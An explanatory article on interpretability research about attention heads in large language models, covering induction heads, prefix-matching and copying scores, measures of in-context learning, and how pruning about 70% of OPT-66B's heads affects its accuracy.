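# Overlap between pruning-resistant attention heads and induction heads in large language models

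## Attention heads, in-context learning and pruning

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Most such models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer contains many attention heads, small units that work in parallel and move information from one position in the text to another. Small models have dozens of heads, and large models have thousands. Since 2019, researchers have repeatedly found that they can switch off many of the heads in a trained model with little effect on its performance, but that removing certain others seriously harms it. The function of these more important heads is relevant to how language models pick up a task from a few examples in a prompt. One possible explanation for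 this ability is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it.

### What an attention head computes

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In OPT-66B, a model from Meta with 66 billion parameters, the list has 9,216 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (64 in OPT-66B), each consisting of a set of attention heads followed by a feed-forward network. The attention heads and the feed-forward network each compute a new vector and add it to the existing one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total at each position the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Layer 40, for example, can use the output of layer 3 because that output is still part of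 the sum.

Let $x_i$ be the residual stream at position $i$. A head multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i.$$

The dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$ measures how well the two match. The head divides these scores by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the query (128 in OPT-66B), because dot products of long vectors tend to be large and large scores can stall training. A softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

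$$A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right).$$

Finally the head averages the values with these weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix, and adds it to the residual stream at position $i$:

$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j.$$

The sum stops at $i$ because a model like OPT may use only the current token and the ones before it.

A head's queries and keys determine which tokens it reads from, and its values and output matrix determine what information it carries over. Elhage and colleagues stress that these operations are separate, so a head can be scored for finding the right earlier token and, independently, for copying it. They also show that a layer's attention output is the sum of its heads' outputs. This is mathematically equivalent to the original formulation, which joins the heads' results end to end and multiplies them by one large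 matrix. Removing a head therefore means dropping its term from the sum, which leaves the rest of the layer unchanged. OPT-66B has 72 heads in each layer, 4,608 in total. In newer models such as Llama 3, groups of heads share keys and values for efficiency, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains, but each head still has its own queries and output, so it can be removed the same way.

The feed-forward network multiplies the vector at one position by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function (in OPT, setting negative numbers to zero), and multiplies the result by a second matrix. It does this at every position separately, so it moves no information between tokens. The feed-forward networks hold most of the model's parameters, 43.4 billion of the 66 billion in OPT-66B.

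In the text "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the residual stream at "Jordan" initially represents only the surname. An attention head can add the information that the previous token was "Michael". The feed-forward network at that position then receives both names and can add what the model has stored about the basketball player. A later head can carry this to the end of the text, where "basketball" becomes the likely next token. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same two names to illustrate how feed-forward networks combine features and recall facts about the combination. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) had earlier conjectured that each unit in such a network pairs a pattern in the text with the tokens that tend to follow it. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) found support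 for the view that heads pass information about the sequence to feed-forward networks, which hold the memories. If that is right, removing heads leaves most of a model's stored knowledge in place but removes some of the ways the model retrieves it.

### Two measures of in-context learning

In-context learning means performing a task from instructions or examples in the prompt, without changing the model's weights. Brown, Mann and colleagues made it famous with the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). In an example from *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2022), the model is given "dogs → bark, lions → roar, ducks →" and continues with "quack". A prompt with only an instruction is zero-shot, a prompt with one solved example is one-shot, and a prompt with several is few-shot (Brown and colleagues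 typically used 10 to 100). The word "learning" may be too strong, because Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one it already met in training.

The obvious way to measure in-context learning is few-shot accuracy, the share of queries a model gets right when the prompt contains a few solved examples. For example, in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) gave their models 100 prompts for each of 19 tasks, each with ten solved examples and one query.

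The other measure involves no task at all. Language models predict late tokens in a text better than early ones, since they have more context to go on. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues put a number on this in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a lower loss means a better prediction. They compared the average loss on the 50th token of a text with the average loss on the 500th:

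$$\text{token-loss difference} = L_{50} - L_{500}.$$

The name comes from Yin and Steinhardt. Olsson and colleagues call it an "in-context learning score" and reverse the subtraction, so a better model gets a more negative number. They acknowledge that token positions 50 and 500 are somewhat arbitrary, but they got similar results with other choices.

These measures change differently as models grow. Olsson and colleagues found a token-loss difference of about 0.4 nats (units of natural logarithm) in nearly every model they trained, from one with two layers to one with 13 billion parameters. This means that the probability of the correct token, averaged geometrically, is about one and a half times as high at position 500 as at position 50. Brown and colleagues found that few-shot accuracy across 42 benchmarks rose with model size, and faster than zero-shot accuracy did. The token-loss difference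 therefore does not capture the same skill as few-shot accuracy, because otherwise a two-layer model would be about as good at learning from examples as a model thousands of times its size.

Olsson and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Large models gain most of their advantage over small ones within the first ten tokens of a text, so a subtraction that starts at token 50 cancels it. The measures also differ in how much copying helps. Ordinary text is repetitive (a surname on the first line will probably appear again), so a model can predict late tokens better just by reproducing earlier sequences. In the prompt about animals, "quack" does not appear before the answer, so copying alone cannot produce it.

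Olsson and colleagues knowingly chose between two conceptions of in-context learning, preferring the token-loss difference as the more general one, although it isolates no particular behaviour. A claim that certain heads "drive in-context learning" is incomplete without the measure used, and Yin and Steinhardt later found that the two measures respond to the removal of different heads.

### Pruning and ablation

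Pruning means removing parts of a trained network, either to make it smaller and faster or to learn which parts it needs. The basic step in pruning is ablation, which means disabling a component and seeing what changes. Zero ablation replaces a head's output $h_i$ with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with $\bar h$, the head's average output over a reference set of texts.

Zero ablation is equivalent to removing a head. Bansal and colleagues note that if a head's output is always zero, one can delete its query, key and value matrices, along with its share of the output matrix. But zero ablation may damage the model even when the head conveys nothing about the text. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) gives the example of a head that adds 100 to the residual stream whatever the input. Later layers have adapted to this constant during training, so removing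 it can wreck the model's output. Mean ablation keeps the constant and removes only the part of the head's output that varies with the input.

Zero ablation seems to be the harsher method in practice. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) tried both and had to keep more components under zero ablation to maintain good performance. Counting necessary heads by zeroing them therefore gives a number that is, if anything, too high. Mean ablation has the opposite weakness, because the average still contains whatever the reference texts have in common. Yin and Steinhardt averaged over prompts from their own tasks, so an ablated head may still supply information about features those prompts share, such as their layout. Reference sets vary between studies; *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) used 20,000 samples and computed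 a separate average for each token position.

The choice between zero and mean ablation made little difference in one recent case. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The score dropped 40.6% under zero ablation and 36.3% under mean ablation. Removing five random heads lowered the score by about 6%, with a spread nearly as large as the drop. Yin and Steinhardt, who preferred mean ablation, also report that their findings hold when they zero the heads instead.

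### The first pruning experiments

In 2019, two groups working independently and using different methods showed that trained transformers still work without many of their attention heads. Both groups used models that are tiny by today's standards.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, studied translation from English. Their models had an encoder, which processes the source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation. The encoder had 48 heads. Voita and colleagues multiplied the output of each head by a gate, then continued training with a penalty on open gates:

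$$L = L_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_h \bigl(1 - P(g_h = 0)\bigr).$$

Here $P(g_h = 0)$ is the probability that the gate of head $h$ is shut, and a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer heads. The gates ended up almost fully open or almost fully shut, so the result was a normal transformer with some heads missing. On a standard English–Russian dataset, shutting off 38 of the 48 heads reduced BLEU by 0.15 points. BLEU scores how closely a translation matches human ones, from 0 to 100. On film subtitles, an easier task, shutting off 44 heads reduced it by 0.25.

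The heads that remained after pruning had recognisable functions. Some attended to the word directly before or after the current one; Voita and colleagues counted a head as positional if its strongest attention fell on the same relative position at least 90% of the time. Others followed grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its object, clearly better than a baseline that guessed from typical word distance. One head in the first layer attended to the rarest words in the sentence. All these functions were still present with 17 heads left, but with fewer, they began to shift between heads, and positional heads started to track syntax as well. This shift was possible only because the encoder kept training during pruning, so the experiment is stronger evidence about which functions the model needs than about which individual heads it needs.

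In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) zeroed attention heads in trained models at test time, without retraining. In an English–French translation model, only 8 of the 96 encoder heads made a statistically significant difference when removed alone, and in half of those cases the translations improved. The other 88 could not necessarily all be removed together. As Kadem and Zheng (2026) point out in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, if two heads do the same work, removing either has little effect, but removing both may do a lot of damage. When Michel and colleagues removed heads cumulatively, starting with those that seemed to affect the model's loss least, they could prune about 20% of the heads in the translation model and about 40% in BERT, a model for classifying and analysing text, before performance dropped sharply.

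Twenty per cent is far less than the 79% that Voita and colleagues removed. Retraining explains part of the gap. Another part arises because Michel and colleagues also pruned the heads that link decoder to encoder, which were much harder to do without. When they pruned only the encoder's own heads or only the decoder's, the model still produced reasonable translations with a fifth of those heads left.

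Later work has extended the finding to current language models and begun to explain it. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) traces much of the redundancy to heads, concentrated in the later layers, that place nearly all their attention on a marker at the start of the text, where it has little effect. However, whether a head is redundant depends on the test used. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) pruned heads in three models while preserving their performance as language models, but the pruning cut their verbatim reproduction of memorised text by 44 to 94%.

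Neither of the 2019 studies involved in-context learning. A translation model does one task, so the head functions that Voita and colleagues listed may not apply to a model that is given its task in the prompt. OPT-66B is a model of this second kind. Bansal and colleagues removed about 70% of its heads without retraining and saw little change in its average accuracy on 14 tasks. One question is whether the surviving heads in a model that large perform induction, which means finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what came next. Another is whether in-context learning needs only induction heads or also depends on other kinds, such as function-vector heads, whose outputs encode the task.

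## How a head is scored for prefix matching and copying

Bansal and colleagues gave every head in OPT-66B two scores to learn whether the heads that survived pruning perform induction. The prefix matching score measures how well a head finds the right earlier token, and the copying score measures how well it reproduces that token. Both scores come from Olsson and colleagues, who based them on a mechanism that researchers had worked out in very small models.

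### The induction circuit

Suppose a text contains the tokens [A][B] and, some way further on, [A] again. Induction predicts that [B] comes next. A single head cannot make this prediction, because the attention it pays from one position to another depends only on what the residual stream holds at those two positions. At the start, the position of [B] holds only B, with no trace of the A before it. The job therefore takes two heads in different layers:

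1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one just before it. At [B] it reads A and adds a mark to the residual stream that amounts to "comes after A".
2. In a later layer, the induction head processes the second [A]. Its query there encodes A. Its key at [B] encodes the mark left by the previous-token head, which is also about A.
3. Query and key match, so their dot product is large and the softmax puts most of the head's attention on [B].
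4. The head's value and output matrices carry the identity of B itself to the current position, where it raises the logit of B. A logit is the number a model gives each token in its vocabulary before a softmax turns these numbers into probabilities.

The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in the training data.

Olsson and colleagues tested this account by letting each head blend the key at a position with the key at the position before it, which removes the need for a previous-token head in an earlier layer. One-layer models normally show little improvement from early to late tokens, but with this change they improved much as deeper models do. In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research replaced the attention of each head in a two-layer model with an idealised pattern and measured how much of the head's contribution to the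 loss remained. Forcing the previous-token head to attend exactly one token back preserved 99% of its contribution. For the induction head, a pattern that attended only to the first token and to exact matches of [A][B]...[A] preserved about 65%. Allowing for matches on two tokens in a row added another 10 percentage points, which still left about 25% of the induction head's contribution unexplained, even in such a small model.

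This kind of dissection is much harder in large models, so Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head must attend to the token that induction would predict next (prefix matching), and its output must raise that token's logit (copying). The tokens are random because in ordinary text a head might attend to [B] merely because it is a plausible continuation. One sentence of the definition has been misleading since a correction in September 2022. It describes the head as attending to tokens "followed by" the current one, which literally means the token before the earlier [A], but the next sentence makes clear that the target is [B].

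### The prefix-matching score

Bansal and colleagues rank OPT-66B's vocabulary by frequency and discard the 4% most common and the 4% least common tokens. From the rest they draw $L$ different tokens at random, write the sequence out four times in a row, and run the model on it. They then go through the second, third and fourth copies token by token. For each token they find its earlier occurrences and add up the attention the head pays to the tokens right after them. The score is the average of these sums:

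$$\text{prefix matching} = \frac{1}{3L}\sum_{i=L+1}^{4L}\;\sum_{m=1}^{c(i)-1} A_{i,\,i-mL+1}.$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the attention from position $i$ to position $j$, and $c(i)$ is the number of the copy that contains position $i$. The final score is the average over 100 sequences, with $L$ rising from 25 to 223. The lengths vary because OPT-66B can process texts of up to 2,048 tokens.

The sequence A B C A B C is a small example, with only two copies of three tokens. The table gives a hypothetical head's attention from each position in the second copy, with the targets in bold.

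| From | 1: A | 2: B | 3: C | 4: A | 5: B | 6: C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4: A | 0.05 | **0.80** | 0.05 | 0.10 | | |
| 5: B | 0.10 | 0.05 | **0.70** | 0.05 | 0.10 | |
| 6: C | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | **0.60** | 0.05 | 0.05 |

At position 4 the current token is A, which occurred at position 1, so the target is position 2. At position 6 the current token is C, which occurred at position 3, so the target is the A at position 4. The score is $(0.80 + 0.70 + 0.60)/3 = 0.70$. With a third copy, the A at position 7 would have two targets, at positions 2 and 5. A head that gave them attention weights of 0.5 and 0.3 would get 0.8 for that position, so dividing attention between earlier copies does not lower its score.

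That last point is based on the code. Bansal and colleagues describe the score as an average over attention entries, as do Olsson and colleagues. With four copies, there are twice as many targets as positions to attend from, so a literal average could not exceed 0.5. But Olsson and colleagues report a head with a score of 0.94, so they must also have summed the attention to the targets.

A perfect prefix-matching head scores 1. A head that spread its attention evenly over all available tokens would score about 0.03 on Bansal and colleagues' shortest sequences and less than 0.004 on their longest, so even a score of 0.1 is far above chance.

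### The copying score

To score copying, Bansal and colleagues use random sequences of 100 to 892 tokens with no repeated tokens. They feed each sequence directly through the head and multiply its output by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final vector into logits. A softmax then turns these logits into the probabilities the model would assign if its final vector were the head's output alone.

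At each position $i$ they look only at the tokens the head could attend to, those from 1 to $i$. Let $p_j$ be the probability of the token at position $j$ and $\bar p$ the average of these probabilities. They subtract the average, set negative results to zero, and compute what share of the total rise belongs to the token with the most attention, at position $j^*$:

$$r_j = \max(0,\; p_j - \bar p), \qquad \text{copying}_i = \frac{r_{j^*}}{\sum_{j \le i} r_j}.$$

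The head's copying score is the average over all positions and all 100 sequences.

Suppose the text so far is P Q R S and the head attends mostly to Q. Its output gives the four tokens probabilities of 0.01, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.02, and the rest of the vocabulary shares the remainder. The average of the four is 0.04. Q is 0.04 above average and R is 0.01 above, while P and S are below average and count as zero. The copying score at this position is Q's share of the total, $0.04/0.05 = 0.8$. If the head had attended mostly to P and produced the same output, the score would be 0.

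Nothing in these sequences repeats, so a head has nothing to match, and the copying score measures only whether it reproduces the tokens it attends to. A head that always attended to the current token and reproduced it would score very well but be useless for induction. This helps explain why Bansal and colleagues found many more heads with high copying scores than with high prefix-matching scores. Only heads that score well on both are plausible induction heads.

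### Variants in other studies

Bansal and colleagues adapted their test from a smaller one by Olsson and colleagues, who averaged over ten sequences of 25 tokens. Olsson and colleagues computed the copying score directly from the logits, without a softmax, and rescaled it to run from −1 to 1, so a score of 0.2 in their work is not comparable with 0.2 for OPT-66B.

Later studies mostly leave copying out. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, scored the heads of Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B for prefix matching alone. Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, did the same for Llama-3.1-8B. Yin and Steinhardt used a simpler form, with 50 random tokens $r_1 \ldots r_{50}$ followed by a single second copy $r'_1 \ldots r'_{50}$:

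$$S_I = \sum_{i=1}^{50} A_{r'_i \to r_{i+1}}.$$

They averaged this over 1,000 sequences and normalised it to lie between 0 and 1. Each token has only one earlier occurrence, so each position has only one target. This two-copy form is still in use. *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026) applies it with 40 sequences to language models that transcribe speech.

| Study | Tokens per copy | Copies | Sequences | Copying scored? |
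|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | 25 | 4 | 10 | Yes |
| Bansal and colleagues | 25 to 223 | 4 | 100 | Yes |
| Crosbie and Shutova | 50 | 4 | 5 | No |
| Doan and colleagues | 50 | 4 | 5 | No |
| Yin and Steinhardt | 50 | 2 | 1,000 | No |

Researchers also use different cutoffs for what counts as an induction head. Yin and Steinhardt take the top 2%, which is about 20 of the 1,024 heads in Llama 2 7B. Crosbie and Shutova take the top 1% and the top 3%. In Llama-3-8B, about 3% of the heads score 0.3 or more, and a few reach 0.98. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counts every head above 0.3 and finds 13 to 15 of them in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters. A percentage cutoff always selects the same number of heads in a given model, however many perform induction. A fixed threshold avoids this problem but is arbitrary, since Olsson and colleagues found that scores form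 a continuum.

Crosbie and Shutova, and Doan and colleagues, both argue from the OPT-66B results that copying is too common to distinguish induction heads from other heads. This is a good reason not to select heads by copying score alone, but it does not show that the score can be dropped, because a head that matches prefixes may not copy.

The evidence on whether prefix matching and copying go together is mixed. Olsson and colleagues found that heads with high prefix-matching scores tend to copy as well. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, also report a high correlation, but their main models had only 50 to 350 million parameters. In Llama-2-7b, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found a correlation of 0.63 between prefix matching and a causal measure of copying, which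 leaves more than half of the variation unexplained.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) applies a stricter test to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, requiring a head to be in the top 5% for both prefix matching and copying. About 51 of the 1,024 heads are in the top 5% for matching, and only seven of these are also in the top 5% for copying, compared with the two or three expected by chance. Adding the copying requirement therefore shrinks the set of "induction heads" by a factor of about seven. The other 44 or so heads may still copy, but too weakly to reach the top 5%.

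### Where the scores mislead

Both scores describe what a head does on an artificial input, not how it does it. Crosbie and Shutova acknowledge this by calling the heads they select "behavioural" induction heads, for which the score is a proxy. Olsson and colleagues checked their scores against the weights of small models without feed-forward networks, and the two agreed well, but nobody has made that check for OPT-66B.

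The copying score counts only a head's direct effect on the logits, so it misses any influence that depends on later layers processing the head's output. In a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues describe a head in layer 21 that copies text literally and scores 0.75 for prefix matching and 0.89 for copying. A head in layer 7 that helps to translate between English, French and German scores 0.85 for prefix matching but only 0.20 for copying. They guess that later layers have to complete the translation head's computation. If so, the score understates copying by early heads in general, which may partly explain why high copying scores in OPT-66B occur mostly in its later layers.

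Feucht and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring copying causally. They run a model on a repeated random sequence and save a head's output at the point where the model is about to copy the next token. They then insert this output into a second run, in which the first copy consists of different tokens, so there is nothing to copy. The head's score is how much the inserted output raises the probability of the original token. The score includes effects that pass through later layers, but computing it requires extra runs of the model for every head.

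Prefix matching also has a limitation, because it measures attention at only one exact position. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) trained models with a penalty on high prefix-matching scores, and some still learned to repeat random sequences by reading the information from a position next to the expected one. This may be rare in ordinary training, which includes no such penalty, but a low score still does not prove that a head plays no part in copying. A high score may not be enough to prove that it does. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces which training examples strengthen induction heads, and its method worked less well when it measured only a head's attention pattern and ignored its output.

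Random tokens keep out memorised phrases, but they are a further source of error because models are not trained on such text, and a head may behave differently on it. For example, Olsson and colleagues found that some heads that match prefixes in real text score far too low on test sequences without a special start token. They included that token in their prefix-matching test but forgot it in their copying test. Bansal and colleagues' published algorithm does not add one, so some scores for OPT-66B may be too low. The ranking of heads seems more stable than their scores. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) tested a model that processes both speech and text, using random sequences of text tokens, speech tokens and a mixture. Much the same heads stood out each time, but their scores varied with the input.

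The test also doesn't show some differences between heads that pass it. Olsson and colleagues often saw induction heads that match several preceding tokens instead of one. When all the tokens in a sequence are different, matching one token or three identifies the same position, so both kinds of head get nearly the same score.

### Heads that match by meaning

In-context learning requires much more than literal repetition. Olsson and colleagues suggest that large models follow an approximate rule in which, given [A\*][B\*]...[A], where A\* resembles A, a head promotes a B that resembles B\*. Their translation head, for example, attends to the word in the other language that should come next. Another head handled an invented classification task in which each line contained two words, such as a month and an animal, followed by a number for that combination. When the model had to supply the number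 for "January bird", this head attended mostly to "April fish", a line of the same type, rather than to "grey bird", which shares a word. Across similar problems, it placed about 65% of its attention on lines of the right type. Both heads also score highly for prefix matching on random tokens, so the standard test finds them, but it doesn't reveal these wider abilities.

The test may miss other heads that work with meaning. In *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) looked for heads in InternLM2-1.8B that attend to one word and raise the probability of a related word. For instance, a head might attend to "pen" and raise the probability of "writing". They adapted Bansal and colleagues' copying score by replacing the attended token in the numerator with the related one. They counted only cases where the head's attention to the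 first word was more than 2.2 times its attention to any other. The best heads scored close to 0.3 for the relation between a verb and its subject or object, while arbitrary pairs of words scored less than 0.1. For each of seven semantic relations, such as "used for" or "part of", they found 5 to 15 heads.

Ren and colleagues call these semantic induction heads, but their test measures only what a head outputs once it attends to a word. It does not check whether the head found that word by looking for an earlier occurrence of the current token, which is the defining step of induction. A head that promotes "writing" when it attends to "pen" is not copying "pen" either, so it could fail the standard tests for both prefix matching and copying. Ren and colleagues also found that these heads form at about the same point in training as the ability to discover patterns in few-shot prompts. That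 makes them candidates for explaining in-context learning, but the correlation in timing does not show that they cause it.

Feucht and colleagues describe concept induction heads, which are closer to induction in the original sense but copy whole words instead of single tokens. A model may split "waxwing" into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". An ordinary induction head, which they call a token induction head, copies these one at a time. A concept induction head attends to the end of the word, where the model tends to gather the word's meaning, and copies that meaning in one step.

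To find such heads, they changed one detail of their causal test. They placed a word of several tokens after the random sequence and saved each head's output just before the word was due to reappear. They then inserted this output into the run with nothing to copy and measured the probability of the word's second token, "ax", at the following step. A head that copies only the next token would make the first token, "w", more likely, but not "ax". If "ax" becomes more likely, the head probably carries information about the whole word. It might instead be copying a list of several tokens, so they repeated the test with random tokens in place of words. The largest effects were then at most a third as strong.

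In four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the heads that did best on this test were mostly different from the best token copiers, though a few heads did well at both. The two scores were negatively correlated in three of the models and uncorrelated in the fourth. Removing one kind of head damaged different tasks than removing the other, though this difference was less clear in Pythia-6.9b, the model with the least training.

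The standard prefix-matching score largely misses concept induction heads. It uses random tokens, which form no words, so these heads have little to match. On real words, they attend to the word's last token, whereas the score measures attention to the next token. In Llama-2-7b, their scores for attending to the next token reached only about 0.20. Such a head could therefore survive pruning yet add very little to the model's total prefix-matching score.

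## How pruning chose the surviving heads of OPT-66B

To decide which heads to prune, Bansal and colleagues gave each head an importance score, which estimates how much OPT-66B relies on that head when it answers real questions. They ranked all 4,608 heads by this score and removed the lowest-ranked first. Prefix-matching and copying scores don't measure this reliance, because they describe a head's behaviour on random tokens, where the model has no task to perform.

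### The importance score

The obvious way to measure a head's importance is to remove it and see how far accuracy falls. Bansal and colleagues call this drop the oracle score, and they computed it for the model's 64 feed-forward networks. Doing the same for its 4,608 heads would have taken too long. With 14 tasks, each tested with zero, one or five solved examples in the prompt, they would have had to run 4,608 × 42 evaluations, or about 194,000, on a model with 66 billion parameters. Removing heads one by one takes a lot of compute even for much smaller models. Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2025), in *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization*, tried it on four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, but only in four layers of each.

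Bansal and colleagues instead used an estimate that Michel and colleagues had applied to translation models and BERT. Let $x$ be a prompt and $y$ the correct answer, which has $T$ tokens. The loss is the average over the answer's tokens:

$$L(y \mid x) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} \log p(y_j \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{j-1}).$$

Let $z_h$ be the output of head $h$ before it passes through the output matrix. The importance score multiplies this output by the gradient of the loss, which gives the rate at which the loss changes when each number in $z_h$ changes slightly:

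$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left|\, z_h^{\top}\, \frac{\partial L(y \mid x)}{\partial z_h} \right|.$$

To see why this product measures importance, imagine a dial $g$ that multiplies the head's output. At $g=1$ the head works normally, and at $g=0$ it is gone. The slope of the loss at $g=1$ is exactly $z_h^{\top}\,\partial L/\partial z_h$. If the slope stayed the same all the way down to zero, removing the head would change the loss by

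$$L(g{=}0) - L(g{=}1) \approx -\, z_h^{\top}\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_h}.$$

Suppose a head's output is $(2, -1)$ and the gradient is $(-0.03, -0.01)$. Their dot product is $-0.06 + 0.01 = -0.05$, so removing the head should raise the loss by about 0.05, and its score on this prompt is 0.05. The method is fast because one forward pass and one backward pass (the computation that produces the gradients) over a dataset give the scores of all 4,608 heads.

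The formula takes the absolute value, so it does not distinguish between heads that help and heads that harm. If the gradient in the example had the opposite sign, removing the head would lower the loss by 0.05, but the head would still score 0.05. Such a head would be unimportant by the oracle score. The model might therefore do better without some of the surviving heads.

The score also depends only on the loss for the correct answer, but accuracy on a multiple-choice task depends on how the correct option compares with the wrong ones. A head that made every option more likely by the same amount would get a high score without affecting accuracy.

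### Removing heads 10% at a time

The 14 tasks are three sets of science questions (ARC Easy, ARC Challenge and OpenBookQA), three tests of everyday reasoning (HellaSwag, PIQA and Winogrande) and eight tasks from SuperGLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests. The SuperGLUE tasks include COPA, in which the model picks the more likely cause or effect of an event, and ReCoRD, in which it answers questions about long passages.

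For each task and each number of examples, Bansal and colleagues ranked the heads, then zeroed them in steps of 10% (about 460 heads), starting with the lowest-ranked, and measured accuracy after each step. Average accuracy barely changed until about 70% of the heads were gone, or roughly 3,200 heads containing 15 billion parameters. The feed-forward networks tolerated far less pruning. The most important heads were mainly in the middle layers.

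Most tasks followed the same pattern as the average, but a few did not. On the SuperGLUE tasks WSC and CB, zero-shot accuracy was higher with 70% of the heads removed than with none removed. Some of the removed heads may have been lowering accuracy, or accuracy on these tasks may be noisy. On MultiRC, another SuperGLUE task, the full model already did badly, so a flat curve there is weak evidence that the removed heads were unnecessary.

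Bansal and colleagues ranked the heads separately for each of the 42 combinations of task and number of examples, so the 70% figure covers 42 sets of roughly 1,400 surviving heads rather than one fixed set. They also averaged each head's score over the 14 tasks to get an aggregate ranking, which they used in their main comparison with the induction scores. An aggregate makes sense only if the tasks rely on much the same heads.

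### How far the tasks share their important heads

Bansal and colleagues compared the tasks' head rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was positive and statistically significant for every pair of tasks, but with 4,608 heads, even a correlation of 0.04 would be significant at the 1% level they used. The ranking for ReCoRD had the least in common with the others. Its zero-shot correlation with the rankings for both COPA and Winogrande was only 0.13.

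Pruning 70% of the heads leaves the top 30%, so which heads are in that group matters more than their exact order. ReCoRD's top 30% shares 71% of its heads with COPA's and 76% with Winogrande's, or about 1,000 of 1,382 heads in each case. Unrelated rankings would share 30%, or about 415 heads.

So much overlap is surprising alongside a correlation of 0.13. If two tasks shared 71% of their top 30% of heads and otherwise ordered the heads at random, their rank correlation would be about 0.37. The rankings must therefore be negatively correlated within the top group, within the rest, or both. Bansal and colleagues do not explain why.

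Bansal and colleagues also tested sharing directly on COPA, Winogrande and ReCoRD, by pruning the model with one task's ranking and measuring its accuracy on another. In the zero-shot setting, the choice of ranking hardly affected accuracy until half the heads were pruned. With 70% pruned, however, accuracy on COPA and Winogrande fell sharply under ReCoRD's ranking. Despite an overlap of 71 to 76%, the 330 to 400 heads that differed evidently had a large effect on accuracy. This effect was weaker with one example in the prompt and disappeared with five, which the researchers take as a sign that the important heads converge across tasks when the prompt contains examples.

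Changing the number of examples also changes the ranking. For the same task, the average correlation between rankings was 0.39 for zero and one example, 0.37 for zero and five, and 0.41 for one and five. Bansal and colleagues correctly expected the one-example and five-example rankings to be the most alike, but the differences are about as small as the variation between tasks. It is also hard to say whether 0.4 is high or low, because ranking the heads twice for the same task with different random examples would probably produce some disagreement, and the researchers did not measure how much.

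The aggregate ranking excluded two tasks, MathQA and LAMBADA. On MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems, pruning with the aggregate ranking gave accuracy within one or two percentage points of pruning with MathQA's own ranking. The aggregate ranking worked less well on LAMBADA, in which the model must predict the last word of a passage. LAMBADA is closer than MathQA to ordinary text prediction, so the heads that matter most for predicting text may differ from those that matter for answering questions.

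### Weaknesses of the ranking

The importance score may only approximate how much a head matters to a task. At the 70% mark, zero-shot accuracy on ReCoRD was higher with the aggregate ranking, which averages over 14 tasks, than with ReCoRD's own ranking. If the score measured importance exactly, a task's own ranking should be hard to beat with an average.

One source of error is that the score is a first-order estimate. It measures the slope of the loss while the head is fully on, but pruning turns the head off completely, and the slope may change a great deal in between. When Nguyen and colleagues removed single heads and tested their models on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, most removals did little harm or even raised accuracy. But in three of their four models, removing head 3 of the first layer reduced accuracy to almost zero. They did not compute gradient scores, so it is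 unclear whether the estimate would have identified this head. The largest accuracy gains they reported are less convincing, because they picked the best result from many heads on small groups of problems.

Another weakness is that Bansal and colleagues computed the scores only once, on the full model. After the first few cuts, the remaining heads receive different inputs, and a head that was redundant may become essential because its duplicate is gone. They acknowledge that their approach is simple and greedy, and cite earlier work in which this kind of pruning underestimated how many heads a model can lose. If the same is true here, 70% is a lower bound on the share of heads OPT-66B can lose on these tasks.

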